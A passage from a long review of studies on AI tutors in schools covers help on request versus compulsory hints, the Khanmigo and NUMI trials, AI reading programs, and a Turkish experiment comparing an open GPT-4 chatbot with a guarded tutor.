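Low achievers did much better in the exam with the AI hints, but they did about as well with plain workbook answers (p = 0.051). Redoing their mistakes on a schedule may have helped them more than what the AI wrote. With only 13 pupils in one group and 10 in the other, the true effect of the hints could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 1.3 standard deviations.

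Self-regulation among high achievers fell with the hints and fell further with the workbook answers, so the decline was not specific to AI. The extra material may have interrupted study habits that already worked. Dai and colleagues offer this explanation for the same pupils' lack of improvement in the exam.

They conclude that schools should give low achievers more compulsory support and high achievers more freedom to ask. Their figures support the recommendation for high achievers better than the one for low achievers. The effect of help on request on exam scores differed by 0.57 standard deviations between the top and bottom thirds of pupils. Judging by the printed standard errors, that difference is unlikely to be chance (p about 0.01), but the corresponding difference for compulsory hints could easily be (p about 0.15). No experiment assigned some pupils to compulsory hints and others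 to help on request, so the two can only be compared across semesters.

The experiments also measured autonomy differently. The first used 15 questions about self-regulated learning, while the second used a longer questionnaire on learner autonomy, originally written for people learning English. Help on request lowered the overall score by 0.27 standard deviations across the whole group. Scores fell on questions about managing one's own study, which overlap with self-regulation, but not on those about freedom and relationships with teachers. In both experiments, pupils rated themselves, and nobody observed how well they planned or checked their work.

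Only 42 of the 87 pupils who could request any kind of help did so. If the service affected only those 42, their autonomy scores must have fallen by about 0.57 standard deviations to produce the group's average. Some of the others may have rated their autonomy lower because they had a notebook full of instructions for a service they never used.

Pupils did not always use the help they had asked for. The researchers questioned six low and middle achievers about this, and five had only glanced at the material or had not tried the problems. High achievers studied the material closely, and some turned the sheets into personal notebooks.

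### A formula for choosing the help

Shared control had no significant effect on exam scores or autonomy. Some pupils complained that they didn't know what kind of feedback they would get and so didn't know what to do with it. The system chose it by calculating a "learning factor":

$$LF = 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{D} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d_i}$$

Here *D* is the number of different days on which the pupil has reported problems, $c_i$ is the number reported on day *i*, and $d_i$ is how many days ago that was. If the score was below 5, the pupil got new practice problems with hints. From 5 up to 10, the pupil got practice problems alone. At 10 or more, the system chose at random between a practice problem and an explanation.

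A girl who reports one problem on her first day scores 3 × ⅔ + 1 = 3, so she gets hints. If she then reports three problems a day for two days, her score rises to about 6.3 and the hints stop, although under the contingency rule she should get more support. The formula also can't distinguish a pupil who is lost from one who conscientiously reports every slip. The failure of this version is therefore weak evidence about whether pupils and programs can usefully share decisions about help.

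### A ten-minute wait for the tutor

A program can control the timing of help simply by making everyone work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* with 334 university students at a laboratory in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an economics text. An AI tutor was available to 102 of them throughout and to 120 after the first ten minutes, while 112 had only the text. They all then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor.

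The researchers had predicted that reading first would help. Instead, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without a tutor. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 above those without a tutor, a difference that was not significant. The difference between the two tutor groups, 0.21, was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), although the paper's abstract describes unrestricted access as significantly better.

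Students with unrestricted access began slowly and used the tutor more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as it became available, then used it less. Fischer and colleagues think these bursts disrupted learning. But the students who waited also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, which alone could explain a smaller benefit.

This need not contradict the chess result, because the tasks were very different. The economics students had to understand a text and had no exercises the tutor could complete for them, so help was less likely to replace their own work. The session was also too short for them to form a habit of asking, whereas the chess students' requests doubled over 12 weeks. The wait was the same for everyone, whether or not they were stuck. The tutor helped most when students knew less at the start and reported less procrastination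 and less liking for distraction, so freedom to ask may have worked partly because many of these adults could manage that freedom.

Results over a whole course can be much worse. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The trial compared access with no access, so it can't show whether better-timed help would have prevented these declines.

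### Good intentions in three German schools

None of these experiments shows in detail what teenagers ask for when they can ask anything. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), a study from the University of Tübingen, examined the messages that 98 pupils aged 14 and 15 sent to an AI tutor. The pupils were preparing for an exam in a regular maths lesson, working on how to describe real situations mathematically.

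Before the chat, the pupils chose what they wanted from a list of eight goals. About 83% wanted step-by-step examples, 80% wanted tips and strategies, and 70% wanted the tutor to check their understanding. Only 12% chose "just give me the final solutions". The tutor then required at least six relevant messages. Half the pupils sent no more than seven, so many may have stopped soon after they were allowed to.

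| What pupils did in their messages | Average share |
|---|---|
| Asked for something | 73% |
| Planned or organised the task | 18% |
| Said what they did or didn't understand | 6% |
| Judged the tutor's answer | 3% |

About three quarters of the requests were instrumental, so most pupils were not simply demanding answers. But pupils asked the tutor to verify something in only 16% of requests, and more than half of them never did. A pupil who asks for the next step, reads it and asks for another is asking for the right kind of help, but may never find out whether he could have worked out the steps himself.

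Pupils' good intentions did not predict what they asked for, and the only goal that did was wanting the final solutions. Among pupils with that goal, 46% of requests were executive, compared with 19% among the others. The published percentages fit a sample of 76 pupils rather than 98, in which case only nine pupils wanted the final solutions. Abdelghani and colleagues suggest that pupils know which uses of AI are desirable but lack the skills to use it that way. Some pupils may also have ticked the goals they thought the researchers wanted to see.

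Average test scores fell from 67.5% before the chat to 56.9% after it. There was no control group, and the first test had three questions on linear and quadratic problems while the second covered mathematical modelling, so the drop isn't evidence that the tutor made pupils worse at maths. An AI model classified the messages, and human experts were still checking a sample of its classifications when the paper appeared.

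### Should the program decide?

It is tempting to conclude that children ask for help badly, so the program should decide when to give it. That argument depends on four claims:

1. Learners often ask at the wrong time or for the wrong thing.
2. They learn less as a result.
3. A program can choose the moment better.
4. Taking the decision away doesn't do more harm than good.

There is good evidence that many learners ask for help badly, either too often or too rarely. The chess students asked too often. More than half of the physics pupils with help on request never asked, and the bottom third made the fewest requests. Many pupils given the school chatbot Khanmigo also hardly used it. Limiting requests might restrain learners who ask too often but would do nothing for those who rarely ask. These studies report no separate results on help seeking for children under 14. The evidence that younger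 children ask badly rests more on the older research that Wood summarised, in which those who most needed help were the least likely to ask.

Whether badly timed help reduces learning is less clear. In the chess experiment, access to the button reduced learning, and high-school pupils in Turkey also did worse in a later exam after practising maths with an unrestricted chatbot. In both cases, learners could get a solution before working one out. When the help was physics hints or explanations of a text, being free to ask for it did not significantly lower any group's test scores.

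A program can't necessarily tell when to step in. A chess program can identify an important position far better than any student, but the position's importance doesn't show whether a particular student needs help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues) describes when and how to intervene as a fundamental challenge even in chess, and points out that recommending the best move assumes the player can follow it up correctly. The ten-minute wait and the physics formula were both attempts to decide for the learner, and neither produced a significant improvement.

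A mistake is an easier signal for a system to act on. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils, roughly 11 to 14 years old. The tutor prompted pupils to engage with it and led them through problems without giving direct answers. Pupils with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake than pupils who used the same practice program without AI, though they worked more slowly. Among pupils who also had to get three answers right in a row, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the question that matched their first exercise, but this difference was only marginally significant. The trial supports well-structured help after errors, but it had no group that could get the same help only by asking.

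The physics experiments suggest that either approach can harm some pupils. Self-regulation scores fell among high achievers when the system sent the material, and autonomy scores fell among low achievers when pupils had to request it. The chess experiment did not test whether students who had trained without the help button would later use one sensibly. They had practised finding good moves, but not deciding when to ask for help.

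A designer can limit an answer button without removing it. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. Her experiment didn't test either idea, but in Math Garden a delay of a few seconds reduced skipping among primary-school children. A short wait on each problem is very different from locking the tutor for the first ten minutes. Alternatively, the child could ask for a nudge at any time but see the solution only after an attempt.

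Programs can also teach children to ask for help more effectively. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes an earlier system, Help Tutor, that used rules to detect help abuse and gave pupils direct feedback on how they used help. HelpCoach aims to develop the same skill while learners solve programming problems with AI. *HelpCoach* also notes that students often use chatbots outside class, where no such guidance exists. A child whose school program withholds an answer until she has tried the problem may be able to get it immediately from another chatbot at home.

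## School AI tutors that pupils rarely used, and the redesigns that followed

Most American pupils with access to Khanmigo, an AI maths tutor, left it alone, whereas the chess students clicked for help more and more often. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free videos and exercises, launched Khanmigo in 2023, and its founder, Sal Khan, predicted a revolution in learning. Three years later, Khan called it "a non-event" for many students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a reprint of a story by the education news site Chalkbeat.

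Khanmigo is a chat window beside the exercise. Pupils type a question or click a suggested prompt and get a hint or a question in reply, but not the answer. In the first version, pupils chose when to get help, but the program controlled how much they got.

### Two years of remedial maths

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with pupils in grades 6 to 8, aged roughly 11 to 14. The pupils were behind in maths and had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes with a teacher, in groups of about four to eight.

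Before the first year, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades (sixth, seventh and eighth) in each school. Pupils in those grades spent their sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades carried on as before. The chosen grades stayed the same for both years, so a pupil could gain or lose access to Khanmigo by moving up a grade.

For the comparison lessons, four schools used no software, four used only software, and ten combined software with other kinds of teaching. The most common program adapted its exercises to the pupil, but none of the programs had a chatbot. The trial compared the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with a mixture of ordinary remedial lessons, and no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

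Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. They did slightly better on MAP, a maths test the district gives three times a year. The gain was about 0.06 standard deviations per school year over the two years, and 0.08 in the second year alone. This would move an average pupil up two or three places in a group of a hundred.

These averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14. They found almost no effect in the first year (0.02), but the difference between the years could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The software also used pupils' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may have suited that test especially well. Results from the state test, which could check this, were not ready when the paper appeared.

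The licence cost about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain may be worth having. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars.

### The practice or the tutor?

Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo caused the gain, because ordinary practice could explain it. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had estimated 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classes that mastered the most skills for their practice time. But the Tennessee estimate is rough, with a plausible range from zero to about 0.015, so it does not rule out some benefit from the tutor. The earlier study also found that weaker pupils gained less per hour, yet the remedial pupils in Tennessee gained more than that study's average, which Oreopoulos and Low attribute to the supervised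 sessions.

They also found that, among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, while the number of chats made no difference once the analysis allowed for skills mastered. This does not rule out a benefit from chatting. If chatting helped pupils to master fractions, allowing for skills mastered would hide that benefit. Pupils who got stuck more often may also have chatted more, which could make chatting look less helpful than it was.

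The best reason for doubting the tutor's contribution is that pupils used it so little. For the second year, the researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of their exercises. All but 4% of these pupils wrote to Khanmigo at least once, counting clicks on suggested prompts. But the median pupil sent a message on only a third of the days she practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. (A session ran from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.)

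The median pupil wrote in 14% of all sessions, including those without mistakes, so pupils were barely more likely to write in sessions with a mistake. A tenth of pupils wrote in at least half of their sessions with a mistake, and another tenth wrote in fewer than 4%.

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
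| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something off topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Pupils sent an average of about 24 messages each over the year that contained a maths question or some reasoning, and a minority of heavy users raised that average. The short answers are harder to interpret, because a pupil who types "48" may have guessed or worked it out carefully. This is one reason message counts can mislead. Khanmigo also prompts short answers by asking so many questions.

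### Reading programs that many children never opened

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. One trial had 174 children in grades 1 to 5, aged about 6 to 11, at after-school programmes. The other had 181 children in grades 1 to 3, aged about 6 to 9, who were supposed to use the tutor during the school day.

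The researchers randomly assigned some children to work alone and others to work in a small group with a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one trial and middle-school pupils who did well in English in the other. They encouraged the children and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading.

The plan was for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Children working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the after-school trial and 5.2 minutes in the school trial. These averages include the 39% and 47%, respectively, who never logged on. In weeks when children used the program, they spent about 13 minutes on it in the after-school trial and about 26 minutes in the school trial.

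A helper added about one minute of reading a week after school, which was only marginally significant, and 4.4 minutes in school. These gains came even though talking with the helper took up about half of each session. Children with helpers also read 71% and 80% more stories in the two trials, though children working alone read only about 0.3 and 1.1 a week. The helpers did not get more children to log on, and reading scores did not improve. An improvement in scores would have been surprising, given only 22 extra minutes of reading in one trial and 98 in the other over several months.

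These trials show little about what the children wanted. Carly Robinson, the lead researcher, told Chalkbeat that the activities children did instead may have been good for them. *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Chalkbeat's article, reports that the researchers don't know why so many children did not use the program, and that teachers may have given them other work. A six-year-old can't choose to use a reading program if nobody starts the session, and the differences between sites suggest that adults strongly influenced how much children used it. At one school, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, while at the other six sites they averaged about three minutes or less.

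### From a chat icon to an active tutor

For most of the Tennessee trial, Khanmigo appeared as an icon that pupils had to click, with suggested prompts nearby. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the chat to open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, including after mistakes. They could only compare the periods before and after the switch, but their finding suggests that the click was not the main obstacle.

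Khan Academy then redesigned the whole experience to keep Khanmigo active throughout practice. It planned to give all its partner districts this version in summer 2026, after the trial's sessions had ended, so the Tennessee results don't show whether the redesign works.

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that Khanmigo now guides pupils through assignments and offers help without being asked. The help depends on whether the pupil has tried the problem yet and whether the skill is new to her. If she seems to lack an earlier skill, Khanmigo can suggest going back to it. Khan adds in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that it now prompts pupils to explain how they reached an answer.

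The redesign also added rewards. Pupils earn gems as they work and build weekly streaks. They can spend the gems on accessories for the Khanmigo character, and the gems also count towards whole-class challenges. A "Learner Queue" sets out what to do next, with daily or weekly "Missions" that divide the work into smaller steps. Khan Academy says this should reduce pupils' confusion about where to begin. It may also give pupils who used to pick from a list of assignments less freedom to choose their tasks.

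### Khan's explanation and Meyer's

Khan Academy says only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Far more did so in Tennessee, where sessions were compulsory and a single message counted as engagement. WSB-TV quotes Sal Khan comparing the tutor to someone who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help: "Some will; most won't." Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students aren't very good at asking questions.

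Khan argues that the old version required pupils to recognise that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The new version does part of this for them, but "Students retain agency over whether they engage or not."

Dan Meyer, a former maths teacher who writes about educational technology, sees the same history as evidence against the product. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, he asks why such an obviously valuable tool would need to be pushed on pupils more and more aggressively. He rejects DiCerbo's explanation because small children ask questions all the time. He thinks it more likely that chatbots "aren't all that great at inviting, understanding, or answering those questions."

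Meyer's argument from low use is inconclusive, because people often neglect things that would help them, and few children check their sums without a reminder. His point about the quality of the help is stronger. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo when it came out, told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. If that was common, prompting pupils more often would only give them more of the help they disliked.

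Khan's explanation that pupils stay silent because they can't put a question into words also has a weakness. If that is the reason, suggested prompts should help a great deal, since pupils only have to click them. Khanmigo had such prompts throughout the trial, and the 17% figure already includes clicks on them. But a general prompt helps less than a specific question about the pupil's own mistake, and the redesign is meant to provide more of those questions.

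### Was it reasonable to stay silent?

Oreopoulos and Low interpret pupils' silence mainly as help avoidance, which they attribute less to a fault in the tutor than to "a lack of interest in attention and learning". But they did not measure pupils' interest, and a pupil may have good reasons not to write to the tutor.

Suppose a boy multiplies 6 by 8, gets 46 and sees at once that it should be 48. He doesn't need to discuss it with the AI tutor. A girl with a harder problem may look at a worked example or ask the teacher, who has only a handful of other pupils. In both cases, the records show a mistake and no message to the tutor. They would show the same for a pupil who had no idea what went wrong and guessed again.

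Researchers could use existing records to help separate these cases. They could check whether pupils who didn't write to the tutor had opened a hint or a video, and whether they got the next similar problem right, which Khan Academy already studies. But pupils who write to the tutor may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show how not writing affects learning.

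An experiment could better test whether pupils lose out when they don't use the tutor. The program would ask the pupil a specific question about the error after a randomly chosen half of mistakes, and stay closed after the rest. In both cases, the pupil would then get a similar problem to solve without help, and another a week later. Equal results would mean that pupils usually lose nothing when the tutor stays closed, while better results after the questions would mean that they had been missing useful help.

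That still wouldn't show whether an individual pupil had avoided help. To find out, the program could first ask her whether she knew what went wrong. A pupil who says yes and solves the next problem was probably right to carry on. One who says no, turns down help and fails again is a much clearer case of avoidance.

Researchers could also vary how long the help takes. If many more pupils accepted a 20-second explanation than a five-minute one, they would seem to be considering the time help takes rather than avoiding it altogether. A pupil who mainly wants to finish may reasonably decline a long conversation, even if it would teach her more.

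### NUMI: a tutor that starts after a mistake

Part of this evidence comes from Oreopoulos and colleagues' trial of help after mistakes, which also took place in Hamilton County. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils had one maths lesson on a program called NUMI in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later. The lesson had two exercises on one topic, the second usually harder than the first.

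All pupils had the same videos, problems, feedback and worked solutions. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI tutor as well. Separately, they put half of the pupils under a mastery rule, which required three right answers in a row before moving on, while the others could move on much more freely. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, this experiment can therefore separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the practice.

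The test had two questions on the topic the pupil had practised and two on a topic that other pupils had practised instead. The table gives averages for the four groups, calculated from the published estimates. The first four rows cover the first exercise, which almost everyone reached.

| | Free movement, no AI | Free movement, AI | Mastery rule, no AI | Mastery rule, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
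| Questions answered correctly | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Pupils who got three in a row | 30% | 28% | 58% | 57% |
| Minutes from first to last answer | 9.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Later test: practised topic, out of 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Later test: unpractised topic, out of 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The AI tutor made pupils slower but more accurate. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor got about 46% of their questions right, compared with 35% without it. Their error rate was about nine percentage points lower even on the first question, before the tutor had any mistakes to respond to. This early advantage probably came from a hint button that pupils could click before answering.

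Pupils also recovered from mistakes better with the tutor than with worked solutions alone. Under the mastery rule, the attempt after a mistake was right 40% of the time with the tutor and 32% without it. Pupils who eventually got a question right needed about 2.2 further attempts with the tutor and 3.2 without it, but they took about eight minutes with it and five without. A pupil who only wanted her next right answer would therefore have got it sooner by trying again with just the worked solutions.

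The comparison after mistakes is not entirely fair. The hint button prevented some mistakes, so the pupils with AI who still made them may have been weaker than the pupils without AI who did. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated that the button could explain most of the better recovery after a mistake on the first question, but not after a mistake on the second, where the tutor's advantage was 9.4 percentage points and at least 5.9 points remained under their most cautious assumptions.

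Accuracy on later questions is also less certain. Pupils with the tutor were about 11 points less likely to make a mistake on the fifth question, but partly because fewer of them reached it. If everyone who didn't reach it counts as having made a mistake, the difference almost disappears. That is too harsh, though, because some of those pupils had already got three in a row right and moved on.

### A small gain a week later

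The most encouraging result on the later test came from pupils under the mastery rule. On the question that matched their first exercise, 40.2% of those with the tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The plausible range for the difference runs from no gain to about 6.5 points (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the corresponding question from the topic they had not practised, so the tutor group doesn't seem to have been better at maths to begin with.

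A stricter measure is the gap between a pupil's scores on practised and unpractised topics. The tutor did not reliably widen that gap. The test had only four questions, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Slow web pages in some sessions may also have made the tutor less effective, because pupils had to wait for its replies.

On the two practised questions, pupils with both the AI and the mastery rule scored almost exactly the same as pupils with neither. Pupils with only one of the two scored slightly lower, so the effect of the AI differed significantly between pupils with and without the rule (p about 0.03). Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the AI works best when a mastery rule gives pupils a reason to use it, but the results don't show that the combination teaches more than ordinary practice with worked solutions and the freedom to move on.

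The tutor's reported benefit was larger on topics labelled harder, where it raised scores by 5.9 points. But pupils without AI did better on those topics (44% right) than on the ones labelled easier (30%), so this is not convincing evidence that the tutor helps most when the work is difficult.

### Three in a row is not mastery

Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three right in a row from 30% to 58%. Yet pupils under the rule did no better a week later. Luck may partly explain this. A pupil who gets each question right half the time has about a 51% chance of getting three in a row within ten questions, and the longer the rule keeps her practising, the more likely such a run becomes. Other pupils may have understood the method during the lesson and forgotten it by the following week.

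The rule also held back the many pupils who never got three in a row. Only 56% of pupils under the rule attempted the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others. On one sixth-grade topic, the figures were 32% and 70%. A pupil who was stuck on the first exercise could spend most of the lesson there, even if a different problem would have helped her more.

The rule was meant partly to make pupils want help, but it did not noticeably increase their use of the hint button at the start. By the third question, about 45% of pupils with AI under the rule had used the button, compared with 44% of those who could move freely. The rule may have mattered more after several mistakes, when pupils had more reason to worry about getting stuck.

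Requiring a third right answer a day later might test learning better, because pupils could no longer pass by solving a few similar problems in quick succession. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest delayed checks of this kind, along with more varied questions and short explanations from the pupil, but they did not test any of these changes.

### The nudges

The appendix to the NUMI paper describes a series of nudges that the designers used instead of relying on pupils to start a conversation. Some use the pupil's own clicks, and others start automatically.

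- **Before an answer**, a pupil can click "Help me get started". The tutor explains how to approach the first step and offers two options, one of them based on a common misconception. The button then disappears until she has attempted two more questions.
- **After a first mistake**, the tutor names the likely misconception and goes through the solution one step at a time. Each step ends with a question that needs only a short answer or a choice. After later mistakes, the program alternates between this walkthrough and the written solution.
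- **After three wrong answers in a row**, the tutor opens with something warm or funny and reassures the pupil that mistakes are normal before going through the whole solution.
- **When the written solution is on the screen**, she can select any step and get an explanation of the idea behind it.

The instructions also cover pupils who try to avoid the work. If a pupil demands the answer, the tutor redirects her to the problem. If she keeps asking general questions without attempting the problem, it encourages her to try and tells her they will go through the solution together if she gets it wrong. She can skip a walkthrough at any time.

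During the lesson, pupils with both the AI and the mastery rule on average clicked the hint button about twice, went through 2.3 walkthroughs and asked for 3.2 explanations of particular steps. About 42% typed at least one serious message about maths. This looks like much heavier use than Khanmigo received, but the walkthroughs started automatically, and NUMI was new to the pupils, who might not have kept using it as much over two years.

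The experiment can't show which nudges worked, because every pupil with AI got all of them. Testing the same tutor behind an ordinary chat icon would show how much the nudges added. For now, the contrast with Khanmigo suggests that appearing on the screen isn't enough to get pupils to use a tutor. Pupils wrote no more to Khanmigo after its chat window began to open by itself. NUMI's tutor started with the pupil's own mistake and asked a question she could answer with a click.

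### Gems and streaks

Khan Academy introduced its rewards after the Tennessee trial, so their effect is harder to judge. They may well increase practice, and in Tennessee more practice went with higher scores. But pupils earn gems by working through exercises, not by thinking hard about a mistake. A pupil close to a class target might see a conversation with the tutor as a delay, just as some Math Garden players may have skipped problems to get to their next coins.

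The class challenges could create a different kind of pressure. Some children will enjoy working towards a shared goal, while others may keep going mainly because they don't want to let their classmates down. Both would show up as more minutes of practice. In self-determination theory, these are different kinds of motivation, so researchers testing the rewards should ask pupils why they practised as well as how much, and check whether they keep practising once the rewards stop.

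### Control without a measure of autonomy

None of these trials measured perceived autonomy or self-regulation. The researchers recorded practice, messages and maths scores in Tennessee; minutes, stories and reading scores in the literacy trials; and progress, answers and results on the later test in the NUMI experiment. Only the design of each version shows how much control learners had.

Pupils decided whether to start a conversation with the original Khanmigo, while the redesigned version offers help and lets them decide whether to respond. Khan is right that they still have a choice, but a default can change what people choose, as the dotted line did in Decimal Point. NUMI went further by starting the walkthrough automatically, with a button to skip it. Under the mastery rule, pupils could no longer decide when to move on.

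Pupils might welcome some of this, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to ask them. A shy boy who would never ask for help may feel relieved when a tutor offers it, while a girl halfway through working out her own mistake may find the offer irritating.

The effect on self-regulation is just as uncertain. Pupils may learn from NUMI's tutor to stop and examine a mistake, or they may come to rely on the tutor to do it for them. The tutor is also instructed never to mention how many hints remain, which makes it harder for pupils to plan when to use them. Researchers could test for lasting effects by replacing the nudges with a plain chat icon after several weeks. If the nudges had taught pupils to seek help, they should use the icon more readily after mistakes than pupils who never had the nudges, and do better on the next problem.

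## Tutors that give answers, withhold them, or withdraw help step by step

NUMI's tutor led pupils through a solution after a mistake. A chatbot could instead answer whatever a pupil asks, or refuse to give answers. The best-known comparison of these two kinds of chatbot comes from a high school in Turkey.

### An open chatbot and a guarded one

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged roughly 14 to 17. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani also worked on the 12-week chess experiment.

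In the study reported in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic from earlier in the course, pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam question had a close counterpart among the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades.

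The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others had an open chatbot, much like ChatGPT, instructed to help with the problem and do as the pupil asked. The rest had a guarded tutor, instructed never to give the full solution. It was supposed to ask what the pupil had done so far, reveal as little as possible at first, and give more help if the pupil still struggled. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

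| | Books and notes | Open chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, out of 100 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam score, out of 100 | 32 | 27 | 32 |

During practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, who had only books and notes, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the guarded-tutor group scored about the same.

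The 17% is a relative fall, equal to 5.4 points out of 100 or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That estimate adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and graders. A simple comparison of averages gives a fall of 3.5 points, or 11%. Every analysis that Bastani and colleagues report shows some harm, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For the guarded tutor, the plausible range runs from about three points worse than the control group to two points better.

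Pupils with the open chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the guarded tutor rated their own performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were the same. Pupils were also willing to give up exam time to have the AI's help. The open-chatbot group offered about two minutes more than the control group, and the guarded-tutor group offered nearly four minutes more.

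### Copying, or learning from mistakes that weren't theirs?

In 2023, the researchers asked the open chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, for the answer to each practice problem ten times. It was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes may have misled pupils, or pupils may have copied its answers without learning the method.

Because exam questions matched practice questions, Bastani and colleagues could check whether the chatbot's faulty reasoning had misled pupils. If it had, pupils should have done especially badly on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot tended to reason through wrongly, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Pupils' messages also suggest that they were copying answers, since the most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" With the guarded tutor, pupils increasingly offered their own answers, but the tutor had to tell them whether an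 answer was right, so some of those answers may have been guesses.

Unlike the open chatbot, the guarded tutor withheld solutions and had the correct ones to work from. Having the correct solutions probably explains most of its lead during practice. On problems that the open chatbot always got right, the researchers estimated that both AI groups scored about 35 points above the control group.

The same analysis makes it less certain that a reliable chatbot does harm. If the chatbot made no errors, exam scores would fall by an estimated 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Current models rarely get such problems wrong, so an open chatbot would now probably help more during practice, but the experiment can't show whether it would do as much harm afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the guarded tutor's result suggests but does not establish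 that better design can reduce the harm.

Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so it did not measure what they remembered weeks later. The researchers also did not measure perceived autonomy or self-regulation.

### When learners can leave

A teacher and a staff member watched every class in the Turkish experiment to make sure pupils used no other website. A pupil doing homework doesn't have this supervision. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a university teacher describes building a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers, for a course with about fifteen students. The teacher judged it excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could easily open a model without those restrictions in another browser tab.

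Pupils who can't leave may stop cooperating. Anne Katrine Westbye, Harald Eriksen and Marte Blikstad-Balas studied pupils who planned their writing with an AI agent that only asked questions. Hou and colleagues, who review this research in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, say the pupils went from doing the minimum to refusing.

Other children keep trying without making progress. Research on "productive failure" finds that attempting a problem before any teaching can help, but only if a later step pulls the attempts together. A tutor that always withholds answers may never provide that step. If a girl doesn't know that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, asking her what she notices about them doesn't give her that fact.

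Asking questions sometimes works, though. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors praised Google's model for drafting questions that made pupils think harder. Pupils who had its support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while those who had only human tutors solved 60.7%. The developers ran this exploratory trial themselves. The model also worked within a human tutoring service, so a pupil alone with a chatbot may not benefit in the same way.

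*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined the instructions that schoolteachers wrote for classroom chatbots in a pilot. Only about a fifth told the AI not to give direct answers, while 59% asked for some form of scaffolding, most often step-by-step guidance or questioning.

### A button that removed the guardrails

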